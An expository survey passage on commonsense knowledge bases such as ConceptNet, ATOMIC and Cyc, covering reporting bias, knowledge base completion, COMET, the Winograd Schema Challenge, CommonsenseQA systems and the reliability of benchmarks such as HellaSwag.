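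The overlap between two knowledge bases gives a rough estimate of their coverage. If both drew at random from the same stock of facts, the share of one that also appeared in the other would estimate how much of the stock the other contained. About 5.5% of ConceptNet's commonsense triples appear in TransOMCS, which uses the same relations. This suggests that TransOMCS, despite its size, has about a twentieth of the facts of the kind ConceptNet records. Differences in wording hide some shared facts, which lowers the estimate, but both bases are likely to include the facts that come to mind first, which raises it.

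ATOMIC and ConceptNet share well under 1% of their triples, but this is weak evidence about coverage because ATOMIC deals mainly with social behaviour and ConceptNet with objects. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) tried to make such comparisons fairer in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*. They sorted the relations in 20 sources into 13 kinds of knowledge, such as temporal knowledge and knowledge of goals, then merged seven of the sources on that basis and still found little overlap. Hwang and colleagues concluded that manually built bases will never cover every situation a program encounters, and proposed judging a base by how well a model can learn from it.

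### What people leave unwritten

Programs that mine text usually treat frequent statements as more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that this can mislead. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from books, news and blogs, had produced 934,721 instances of the claim that people can have eyes, but only 1,568 of the matching claim about spleens. Gordon and Van Durme also counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text, where "murdered" was about four times as common as "breathed", and people were described as late fifteen times as often as on time. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

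Reporting bias is the gap between how often things are true and how often people write them down. People leave out what their readers already know and dwell on what is interesting. They mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that one is yellow, and hardly anyone writes that a house is bigger than a person. Some facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, almost never appear in text because children learn them before they can talk. Writing facts by hand does not remove the bias entirely. According to Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its knowledge base included only famous people from that time.

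Some of the missing facts can be inferred from what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. If people walk into houses, houses must be bigger than people. But such clues are scattered, and a program that only counts statements will miss them.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the 2013 comparisons to test whether language models, which combine evidence from many contexts, would do better than word counts. They took models of the time, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and compared the scores the models gave to actions with published statistics on how often people do them. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies match. Word counts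 scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so the models were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were. The models were more accurate than word counts on eating and blinking but less accurate on breathing, and they exaggerated how often people die. BERT exaggerated this especially, perhaps because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

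Shwartz and Choi also hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and asked the models to restore them. The models chose the right one of eleven colours about half the time, and nearly 70% of the time after further training on 1.17 million such sentences. But the "right" answer was whatever colour the sentence contained, even if it described a blue cat, so a higher score meant a better match with Wikipedia and not necessarily with the world. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) instead compared the models' answers with people's perception of colour. The answers matched the text more closely than they matched perception, and on average amplified the bias by 5–6%.

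Larger models appear to do better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked two much larger models, PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome the bias that comes from words occurring side by side, even though they learn only from text. The 2020 results are therefore a poor guide to current models, which are more capable still. People show the bias too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

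### Predicting the missing triples

If a knowledge base has gaps, a program might fill them by learning from the facts it already has. Li, Taheri and colleagues (2016), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, trained models to judge whether a triple is true. One of these models first combines the embeddings of a phrase's words into a single list of numbers, so that a triple's two phrases become the lists **h** and **t**. It has a square grid of numbers, M, for each relation r, and computes the score

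$$s(h,r,t)=\mathbf{h}^{\top}M_r\,\mathbf{t}$$

A further function turns the score into a probability. The training data were 100,000 triples from ConceptNet's volunteers, plus false triples made by replacing one part of a true triple with something random. Training adjusts the numbers so that true triples score high and false ones low. The model classified 92.5% of the test triples correctly. Li and colleagues also used it to rank 1.7 million candidate triples from Wikipedia, hoping to add the best of them to ConceptNet.

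The test was too easy for this result to be good evidence that facts generalise. *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* (Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) compared the test triples with their nearest neighbours in the training set and found that 65% were minor rewordings with the same relation. For example, the test contained (egg, IsA, food) and the training set contained (egg, IsA, type of food). Another 22% were minor rewordings with a different relation, and only 2% had no directly related triple in the training set. This overlap arose because the test used the triples with the highest confidence scores. In a random selection from ConceptNet, 29% had no related triple.

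Jastrzębski and colleagues then divided the test triples into thirds by their distance from the training set. They measured distance by the embeddings of the two phrases:

$$d(a,b)=\lVert \mathrm{head}(a)-\mathrm{head}(b)\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{tail}(a)-\mathrm{tail}(b)\rVert$$

The models' F1 scores combine the share of a model's "true" verdicts that are correct with the share of true triples it finds. The best of the earlier models, a small neural network, fell from 0.950 on the closest third of triples to 0.720 on the most distant. If half the triples in the most distant third were false, a program that called everything true would have scored 0.667. A simpler model, which looked only at pairs of elements in a triple, held up better, scoring 0.821 on the most distant third. The distance measure is rough and agrees only weakly with people's judgements of novelty, but the drop also appeared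 when people rated triples from Wikipedia. On a five-point scale, the neural network's top choices averaged 2.47 in the closest third and 1.41 in the most distant.

The embeddings in these experiments came from the volunteers' own sentences, so the models had almost no information beyond the coded facts. This was enough for them to recognise a rewording and, to some extent, a related fact, but not to reliably recognise a new fact about something the volunteers had hardly mentioned.

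### Training a language model on the facts

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built COMET from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Given a head and a relation, COMET writes the tail instead of judging a finished triple, so it can answer questions about things that have no entry in the knowledge base.

The starting point was GPT, an early model from the company OpenAI. The researchers wrote each training triple as a string of words, such as "take a nap", "causes", "have energy". The model reads the head and the relation, then predicts the tail one word at a time. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

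$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{tail}}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_t is the word at position t and x_{<t} is everything before it. For example, with invented figures, if the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 and then "energy" a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.2 × 0.1), or about 3.9. Training then adjusts the weights as it did for ordinary text, one batch of triples at a time. The ATOMIC training set had 710,000 triples and contained none of the test events.

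Crowdworkers judged 77.5% of COMET's first-choice answers for ATOMIC to be plausible, against 86.2% of answers written by people. When COMET gave ten answers to each ATOMIC question, raters accepted about 56%. COMET's figure for first-choice answers on ConceptNet was 91.7%. About 59% of its ConceptNet triples were absent from the training set, but some of these were only shorter versions of triples that were there. For example, COMET generated that a doctor can "save life", where the training set had "save person life".

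The team also trained the same network from random weights, without pretraining on text. On ATOMIC, with ten answers to each question, it was rated 49.5%, against 56.5% for the full COMET. On ConceptNet it was rated 83.5%, against 91.7%. The differences are modest, so the network learned a good deal from the triples alone, though some of that may be standard answers, such as that people feel happy after doing something pleasant. Pretraining did help with mangoes, for example. The only training triple that mentioned a mango stated that it was used for salsa. The network without pretraining classed a mango as a spice, which is reasonable given only that fact, while the pretrained one called it a fruit. On a cruder measure, word overlap with human answers, the pretrained network scored 12.7 with 10% of the triples and the one without pretraining scored 13.2 with all of them, so pretraining nearly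 made up for the missing 90%.

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and ATOMIC 2020. Each model completed 5,000 triples whose heads were missing from the training set, and crowdworkers judged the answers.

| Model | What it received from ATOMIC 2020 | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | nothing | 36.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | full training | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 | a few examples in its prompt | 73.0% |
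| BART | full training | 84.5% |

BART outperformed GPT-3 with about 430 times fewer weights, which Hwang and colleagues took as evidence that hand-written knowledge still mattered. The training triples did not mention the things in the test, however, so anything BART had learned about them had to come from ordinary text. They accept this, and suggest that training on the knowledge base may teach a model an "interface" for expressing what it has already learned more than it teaches new knowledge. The results for the HinderedBy relation, which covers what might prevent an event, fit this well. Raters accepted 1.3% of answers from GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the knowledge base, and 85% from BART, which was. GPT-2 XL had probably learned more than that about what gets in people's way, and may just have given the wrong form of answer. GPT-3 did twice as well as GPT-2 XL when given only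 a few examples, which also suggests that much of the gain came from learning the task.

The quality of the facts still matters under the interface explanation. Raters accepted 28.7% of GPT-2 XL's answers on TransOMCS before training and only 26.9% after, and BART did worse still. Training on millions of inaccurate examples didn't improve the models' answers about new things. But the comparison wasn't designed to separate the effects of knowledge and format. That would take, for example, a model trained on triples in the right format about an unrelated subject.

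### Letting a model write the knowledge base

If the pretrained model already contains much of the knowledge, it can write the triples itself. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, did this with GPT-3. They prompted it with ten events at a time, drawn from 100 that people had written, until it had generated 165,000 different ones. They then gave a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3 ten examples per prompt and asked it for ten inferences about each event in each of seven relations, such as what a person wanted, needed beforehand or felt afterwards. After removing duplicates, they had 6.46 million triples, compared with about 609,000 human-written ones for the same relations in ATOMIC 2020. They estimated the cost at $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, compared with about $40,000, or about six cents per triple, for the human-written ones.

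Raters accepted 78.5% of the raw machine output, against 86.8% of the human-written triples. West and colleagues therefore asked people to mark 10,000 of the machine's triples as right or wrong, and used the marks to train a small filter, called a critic. It learned to reject odd events, such as someone having a fire in the bath, and inferences that contradict the event, such as that a man who can't find his shirt is wearing it. Discarding the fifth it scored lowest raised acceptance to 88.4%. Keeping only the best 2.5 million triples, four times as many as people had written, raised it to 96.4%.

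For some relations, the number of triples overstates their variety. GPT-3 wrote over a million triples about how people feel after an event, but these contained only about 2,000 different answers, while the human writers gave about 12,000 in 62,000 triples. Raters would accept "happy" for many events, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that an answer is informative. Across all seven relations combined, GPT-3's triples were still more varied than the human ones, even after near-duplicates were removed. The test covered only causes, motives and effects in everyday events, and West and colleagues left open whether the method would work for physical knowledge.

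West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL on the machine-written triples, as Bosselut and colleagues had done with human-written ones, and tested it on events from ATOMIC 2020 that it had not seen. Raters accepted 87.5% of its answers when it was trained on the most strictly filtered triples, 78.4% when it was trained on unfiltered ones, and 81.5% when it was trained on human-written ones. They accepted 73.3% of GPT-3's answers, so the smaller model did better even without the filter. West and colleagues suggest that training may have smoothed out some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the smaller model had only one subject to learn. A written knowledge base was therefore still useful for passing on knowledge, and people could read it and remove errors, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

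People supplied the seven relations, the examples and the 10,000 judgements, but GPT-3 generated nearly all of the individual facts. When West and colleagues replaced it with two smaller models, raters accepted about 72% of the triples, so the quality of the knowledge base depended on the model that wrote it. In these results, the pretrained model did most of the generalising. The coded facts had a smaller role, which was to show the model what kind of answer to give and to help people check it.

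## Which systems led the commonsense benchmarks

If pretrained language models did most of the generalising in those experiments, systems built on them should also score highest on benchmarks, where every system answers the same fixed set of questions. A benchmark's leaderboard is the public ranking of those systems. All the benchmarks in this section are written text, so they provide evidence on whether coded facts carry over to new situations but almost none on perception.

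### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that seemed to call for the kind of knowledge Cyc and ConceptNet contain. Its name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader seems to need to know why a council might refuse a permit.

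*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test worked and what became of it. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference has to change which noun a pronoun refers to. A pair doesn't qualify if a program could solve it by matching categories. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. The examiner draws one sentence from each pair at random. A rule of thumb such as "choose the nearer noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

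Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. Answering them all takes several kinds of common sense. One asks what is too large when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it is too large", and the answer changes if the last word is "small". Others depend on which of two stacked sacks has to be moved first, or on how people feel when someone forgets a favour.

Researchers ran the challenge as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016, with six entrants. The organisers used 60 passages from published writing as a qualifying round for the schemas themselves. In one, from *Little Women*, Mrs March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The best system, a neural network, got 58% right. With so few questions, the standard error is about six points, so even this score was not far from what tossing a coin would give. Most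 of the other systems used hand-coded knowledge, which their makers had limited to what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on the new passages.

Ontoprise's chemistry system had also done worse on the real exam than on the sample questions. The contest is strong evidence against fitting rules to known examples, but much weaker evidence against large, general knowledge bases, because these entrants had coded only enough knowledge for a few dozen cases.

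In 2018, a collection of language tests called GLUE turned Winograd sentences into true-or-false questions. After reading the sentence about the councilmen, for example, a system had to mark "The demonstrators feared violence" as true or false. Systems built on BERT, an early pretrained model, at first did no better than a program that always gives the more common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan's team turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns and gave a language model extra training on similar pronoun questions. It got 72.5% of a standard set of 273 sentences right. In June, another team reached 89.0% on the GLUE version, and in November a third reached 90.1% on the 273 sentences. These systems relied on pretraining and practice questions rather than a knowledge base.

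Accuracy rose from chance to 90% in less than two years, and part of the gain came from how researchers posed the question and trained the model. Hwang and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the gains from training on a knowledge base.

Critics have looked for simpler explanations of the high scores. One group found that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by word association. In one example, a tree falls through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people often write about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees. These sentences can't account for the result on their own, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. Another group, led by Yanai Elazar, blamed lenient scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and test material in the models' training text. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the scores of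 existing models dropped significantly. The group studied only models with extra training for the task, so its findings don't show how much the same flaws contribute to the scores of later models that don't need that training.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's creators, concluded that a system can pass it without having common sense. They point out that the fact about trophies and suitcases also applies to a picture on a printed page and to a quart of milk in a bottle. A person can use the fact to pack a box or follow a film in which someone packs one, but a model with extra training on pronouns may be able to use it only to choose between nouns. In an email to Davis in February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence.

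This criticism applies to the language models that passed, but it does not excuse the hand-coded systems, which also had only one narrow task to prepare for and failed at it. The challenge's creators and the builders of knowledge bases had both assumed that a program would need to look up facts and reason with them to choose the right noun, and the result does refute that assumption.

### What a survey found in 2019

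While scores on Winograd's sentences were climbing, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, reviewed the benchmarks that require knowledge beyond the text, along with the methods and resources that researchers had used on them. They sorted the resources into three kinds. Linguistic resources, such as WordNet and ready-made word embeddings, describe the language itself. Common knowledge is what people often write down, such as the Wikipedia facts in DBpedia. Commonsense knowledge is what people seldom state, and for this they listed Cyc, ConceptNet, WebChild and ATOMIC.

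They found that nobody had used a resource of the second or third kind to reach a top score on any of these benchmarks. None of the approaches they surveyed used Cyc, and they saw ConceptNet used only occasionally. Neural networks led virtually every leaderboard.

The gap between the leading systems and people varied by benchmark. In October 2019 RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 89.9% on SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next in a short scene, and people scored 88.0%. On HellaSwag, its harder successor, BERT scored 47.3%, RoBERTa 85.2% and people 95.6%. On MC-TACO, which asks about the timing of events, such as how long they last, RoBERTa scored 43.6% and people 75.8%. Knowledge bases were therefore missing from the top even on tests that left plenty of room for improvement.

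The result depends a little on how Storks and colleagues drew their categories. WordNet groups words by meaning, but it also records that a dog is a kind of animal, and most of ConceptNet's English triples are also facts about categories or words. Systems that used WordNet improved on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. If the survey had classed WordNet with ConceptNet, written knowledge would have looked more useful, though still not dominant.

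The few attempts to use ConceptNet had mixed results. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, adding ConceptNet facts to a neural network lowered its score because irrelevant facts interfered. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, another team searched for chains of ConceptNet links from the question to the story and on to outside concepts, then discarded the less informative chains. Storks and colleagues present this more careful selection as an improvement. The problem of relevance that philosophers had raised thus became a practical one, since a store of millions of facts can make a program perform worse if it picks the wrong ones. The team that won the 2016 Winograd contest with 58% also drew on coded knowledge, by training word embeddings on statements like those in ConceptNet.

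Hand-written logic had one clear success in the survey. On the Triangle-COPA benchmark, a program with a comprehensive set of rules answered 91% of the questions correctly. But the benchmark supplied the questions already translated into logic, which removed the step that makes such methods hard to use on ordinary text. Storks and colleagues doubted that anyone could write enough rules for the larger, more varied tests.

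### CommonsenseQA, a test built from ConceptNet

Systems that used ConceptNet reached the top of one leaderboard, for CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with five possible answers each. People get 88.9% of the questions right. Alon Talmor and colleagues built the benchmark from ConceptNet. For example, if they started from the triple (book, AtLocation, library), they would look up other places where ConceptNet puts books, such as a shelf, a school and a desk. A crowdworker would then write a question about books for which only "library" is right, perhaps "Where can you borrow a book without paying?" Two of the wrong answers came from ConceptNet at random. The worker chose a third from ConceptNet as the most tempting and made up the fourth.

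A retrieval system for such a test has to find useful facts for each answer and pass them to a language model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, built one called DEKCOR that does this simply. For each of the five answers, it looks for a ConceptNet triple that joins the main concept in the question to the concept in the answer. If there is none, it collects all N triples that contain the answer and scores each one:

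$$s_j = w_j\cdot\frac{N}{N_{r_j}}$$

Here wⱼ is the weight ConceptNet assigns to triple j, and N_{rⱼ} is the number of collected triples with the same relation as j. If 20 triples contain "library", ten of them with AtLocation and two with UsedFor, and all have weight 1, an AtLocation triple scores 2 and a UsedFor triple scores 10. The rule favours rarer relations, and the program keeps only the triple with the highest score. DEKCOR then looks up both concepts in Wiktionary and feeds the question, the answer, the two definitions and the triple into ALBERT, another pretrained model. ALBERT scores each answer, and DEKCOR chooses the one with the highest score.

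Other teams tried to make more use of the graph's structure. *KagNet* (2019) reports the best score to that date, using a network that processes the part of the graph relevant to a question, and lists negation and comparison as remaining weaknesses. The method in *QA-GNN* (2021) adds the question and answer to the retrieved part of the graph as an extra node, and a language model scores the relevance of every other node. The nodes then pass numbers to their neighbours for several rounds, so that each node's numbers reflect its surroundings. The program combines the result with the language model's reading of the question.

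These scores on the test questions come from the DEKCOR paper. The last column is for groups of models that vote on each answer.

| System | Knowledge added | One model | Several models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | none | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa + MHGRN | part of a knowledge graph | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| ALBERT | none | – | 76.5% |
| ALBERT + KCR | a ConceptNet triple per answer | 79.5% | – |
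| T5 | none | 78.1% | – |
| UnifiedQA | none | 79.1% | – |
| DEKCOR (ALBERT) | a ConceptNet triple and definitions | 80.7% | 83.3% |

Systems with added knowledge scored about three to seven points higher than systems that used the same language model without it. Part of DEKCOR's lead came from dictionary definitions. One question asks which option is not a quirk of bats. Without the definitions, DEKCOR chose "eating bugs". With the definition of a bat, which mentions that some eat insects, it correctly chose "laying eggs". T5 and UnifiedQA, which had no knowledge base, beat most of the earlier systems that had one, but they were very large for their time.

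The best result came from KEAR, a system described in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). It gave a language model a ConceptNet triple, dictionary definitions, and similar questions with their answers from the training sets of 17 benchmarks. KEAR scored 89.4% on the test questions, half a point above people. That is a difference of about six questions out of 1,140, which is too few to show that KEAR was better than people, but the title's claim of parity is fair.

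They also reported how much each kind of help added on a separate set of 1,221 practice questions. DeBERTaV3, the best of their language models, scored 84.6% alone, 85.1% with definitions, 86.7% with ConceptNet and 87.1% with similar questions. ConceptNet added between 2.1 and 3.1 points, depending on the language model. RoBERTa, from 2019, scored 76.7% without help, about eight points below DeBERTaV3, which dates from 2021 and is only slightly larger. Two years of progress in pretraining therefore raised the score nearly four times as much as adding ConceptNet to DeBERTaV3 did, even on questions that came from ConceptNet.

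The test favoured ConceptNet in several ways. Every question began as a ConceptNet triple, so ConceptNet always contained the link between the question's main concept and the right answer. This removes the problem of coverage, the chief weakness of these bases elsewhere. The benchmark also labels each question with its ConceptNet entry, and each answer is itself an entry, so a program does not have to decide whether "mug" should match "cup", "coffee mug" or "container". The one answer a worker invented might also have no link to the question's concept, and a program that eliminated it and guessed among the rest would score 25% instead of 20%.

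The links alone could not pick out the right answer, because three of the wrong answers have the same relation to the question's concept. ConceptNet puts books in schools and on desks as well as in libraries, and choosing between them depends on how the worker worded the question. The language model had to make that choice. *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports further evidence that reasoning over the graph did little. A very simple network that mostly counts outperformed all the existing graph modules on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. If counting is enough, the graph was probably giving the language model a hint about which answers were well connected, rather than a chain of inference like the one Cyc makes from a child's first step to a parent's smile.

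Of the benchmark rankings, CommonsenseQA's is still the best evidence that written facts can help a strong language model. But its questions closely match the facts in the knowledge base, so it is poor evidence that such facts help in situations their writers did not foresee.

### Language models without a knowledge base

In 2021, Xu and colleagues had good reason to hope that looking up knowledge outside the model would reduce the need for ever-larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in KEAR, but after extra training on CommonsenseQA it got only 73.0% of the practice questions right.

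Developers nevertheless continued with larger models and better training, and the models that then scored highest on commonsense tests generally had no commonsense knowledge base attached. The change is clearest on HellaSwag, because developers still report scores on it for new models. BERT got less than half of the questions right in 2019. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, gets about 92% right when it can see all four possible endings, according to figures in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025). People get about 95%. A developer can also use one such model on every benchmark, whereas a system like DEKCOR needs a method for finding the right entries each time the questions change.

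Early pretrained models made mistakes that anyone with a list of facts would avoid. Bhargava and Ng (2022) collected many of them in *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT completed "Birds have ... legs" with "four", and it gave much the same completions for what birds can do and what they cannot. Models did better on the uses of a spoon than on those of water, which has many more. They had trouble with unconventional uses, such as a glue stick serving as a paperweight, which is another example of the long-tail problem. They also struggled to choose "none of the above", perhaps because those words have no connection with the subject of the question.

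Today's models correctly answer questions such as the one about birds' legs, so a 2019 model's mistakes are a poor guide to how they perform. Bhargava and Ng's explanation is more relevant today than their examples. They found that the models mostly learned associations that people state explicitly in text. Later models are trained on far more text and, in many cases, images, which reduces the problem without removing its cause.

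Benchmark scores don't clearly show which everyday questions still defeat the best models of 2026. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) review more than 300 papers and conclude that models still have trouble with ambiguity and contradiction, with telling causes from correlations, with applying reasoning from one field to another, and with connecting knowledge to physical experience. They also find that answers can change with the wording of the request. These are broad tendencies, and many of the studies behind them tested models that stronger ones have since replaced. Still, they resemble the older difficulties. A model that handles a situation in one wording and fails in another is brittle, like a program with a missing rule, although its failures are harder to predict.

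HellaSwag is no longer very informative about the strongest models, because some of its questions are faulty. Chizhov and colleagues had a language model check all 10,042 questions in the public test set, and compared a sample of its verdicts with people's. The model judged that 8.0% of the questions have more than one correct ending and that in 3.2% the official answer is illogical. A model that scores in the low nineties may therefore be losing most of its remaining marks on faulty questions.

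### What the scores measure

HellaSwag's creators took the opening of a real passage, such as a video description or household instructions, and kept the true ending as the right answer. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and a filtering procedure kept those that models of the time tended to mistake for the right one but people did not. Newer models make that mistake far less often. Some of the wrong endings are garbled, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Chizhov and colleagues report language errors in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions, and in 24.1% of the right endings.

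To find out how much the opening matters, they removed it in one run and replaced it with the dummy Latin text "Lorem ipsum" in another. They tested ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the opening. All ten models got 18% of the questions right from the four endings alone. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers.

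The 68% agreement is easy to misread, because two random guesses among four endings would agree a quarter of the time, and a good model may find the right ending likely with or without the opening. The opening still helped a great deal, raising Qwen 2.5's accuracy from about 70% to 92%. HellaSwag therefore measures both how well a model recognises a sensible sentence and how well it recognises what follows from a situation, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

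How well a model can answer without seeing the question varies from test to test. On PIQA, which asks about the physical handling of objects, the model Gemma 3 scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it, where guessing gives 50%. On WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences that crowdworkers wrote in the style of Winograd's, it scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without. WinoGrande's possible answers are single words, so the answers alone don't reveal which is correct. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag is still a rough guide to a model's general ability, especially alongside other tests.

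Some questions in these benchmarks are not about common sense. For *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), Do, Li and colleagues asked three researchers to classify samples of questions according to whether people learn the answer from everyday experience or from books. In CommonsenseQA, 27% of the sample depended on book knowledge, plus or minus nine points. In its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, the share was 56%, including questions such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. Language models scored four to seven points lower on the questions that did need common sense. The samples are small for measuring a gap of that size, but its direction is consistent with reporting bias, since people write down facts of physics more reliably than facts of daily life.

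If a commonsense benchmark measured a general ability, a model that did well on it should also do well on other tasks that need the same ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open models from six families. They ranked the models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Social IQA, a test about people's motives and reactions. They then ranked the same models on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a character wrongly believes. To compare two rankings they used Spearman's correlation:

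$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here dᵢ is the number of places model i moves between the two rankings, and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

WinoGrande scores predicted scores on the false-belief task well (ρ = 0.883). The commonsense benchmarks also predicted scores on TRIP, a task about how objects change during a short story. For most of the other tasks, the relation was weak or depended on the scoring method, and some correlations were negative for the task of inferring what a speaker implies. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and another task, compared with about 7.7 places if the 23 models had been ranked at random. Choosing a model by its commonsense score would therefore have been only a little better than chance for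 finding the best model for a typical one of these tasks.

Gevers and Daelemans also asked whether the useful predictions reflected common sense or only that some models are better at everything. Once they allowed for each model's size, its family and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, no single correlation was statistically reliable. But 23 models are too few for so many adjustments, so this is weaker evidence against a role for common sense than it may seem. In a separate analysis, they used five families to predict the results of the sixth, and the commonsense scores still improved the predictions for false beliefs and TRIP. Some of the other tasks had only a few dozen questions, which makes their rankings rough and lowers the correlations. The models are older and do not include the leading ones of 2026.

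They also checked whether cleaner versions of the benchmarks predict better, including a version of HellaSwag that Chizhov's group had filtered. These mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and predicted the other tasks no better, so faulty questions are not the main reason the scores carry over so unevenly. A likelier reason is that the tests are narrow. A high score on one set of multiple-choice questions is evidence of skill at that kind of question, whether or not the system used a knowledge base.

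These flaws make the absolute scores unreliable, but they affect the comparison between kinds of system less, since hand-coded systems could also have exploited the faulty endings in HellaSwag. Because of them, a language model's score of 90% does not prove that it has the knowledge Cyc's staff were trying to write down.

### Where the effort went

Leaderboards rank only the systems that people entered. Storks and colleagues compared the number of entries on each leaderboard with the gap between machine and human performance. They found no pattern among benchmarks with few entries, but machines had overtaken people on the few benchmarks with many. Much of the progress on a leaderboard may therefore reflect how many teams worked on it, and by 2019 most teams were working on neural networks.

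Cyc is absent from the rankings because nobody used it on any of the benchmarks in the survey. Researchers could still get a free licence for ResearchCyc in 2019, so price was not the only obstacle. They would also have had to translate the questions into Cyc's logic. In Project Halo, each team had two weeks to translate 100 chemistry questions. At that pace, one team would need more than five months to translate the 1,140 test questions in CommonsenseQA. The need for translation is a serious practical defect in a system meant to help other programs understand ordinary text, but it does not show how many of the questions Cyc would have answered correctly.

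Funding also favoured pretrained models over knowledge bases. Pretraining is expensive, but companies had reasons to pay for it beyond common sense, because the models are useful for translation, programming and search. A better ConceptNet had no comparable market. Kocijan and colleagues describe commonsense reasoning as a small and rapidly shrinking part of AI research. Anand and colleagues' selection of papers is consistent with this, with ten on commonsense reasoning, 27 on mathematics and 33 on computer code.

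The rankings also compare whole systems, which usually differ in several ways. Besides using ConceptNet triples, KEAR had a better language model than DEKCOR, consulted similar questions and combined the votes of more models. Its top ranking doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Similarly, RoBERTa's top ranking on other leaderboards doesn't show that written facts wouldn't have helped it.

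## What happens when a knowledge base is added, altered or removed

To find out how much a knowledge base contributes to a score, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the system the same. They run one language model with and without the facts, scramble the facts to see whether the score falls, or swap them for facts from another source. Removing one part of a system to measure its contribution is called ablation. Most of these experiments used ConceptNet and language models from 2018 to 2021. Those models are much weaker than 2026 models, so the sizes of the gains are out of date, but the experiments are still good evidence on whether programs use coded facts as their writers intended.

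### Attaching a graph to a language model

Most systems attach ConceptNet to a language model in the same few steps. *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a question from CommonsenseQA: "What kind of store does a merchant have if they sell produce?" The right answer is "market".

The program first finds words in the question and answer that match entries in ConceptNet, here "merchant", "store", "produce" and "market". Because ConceptNet doesn't separate the senses of a word, the entry for "produce" may bring in links about manufacturing as well as vegetables.

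Next, the program extracts a small piece of the graph for each of the five possible answers. It takes the links between the matched entries and often adds entries on short paths between them, such as "trading" and "shop" in this case. *KagNet* builds each piece by searching for paths between every pair of matched entries.

Two networks then process the text and the graph separately. The text encoder is a pretrained language model, which turns the question and one answer into a list of numbers, **x**. The graph encoder is a smaller network that turns the piece of graph for that answer into another list, **g**. A final small network combines the two lists into a score ρ:

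$$\mathbf{x}=f_{\text{text}}(q,a),\qquad \mathbf{g}=f_{\text{graph}}(G,\mathbf{x}),\qquad \rho(q,a)=f_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{g})$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer and G is the piece of graph. The program chooses the answer with the highest score. The comparison system has no graph encoder and scores each answer from **x** alone.

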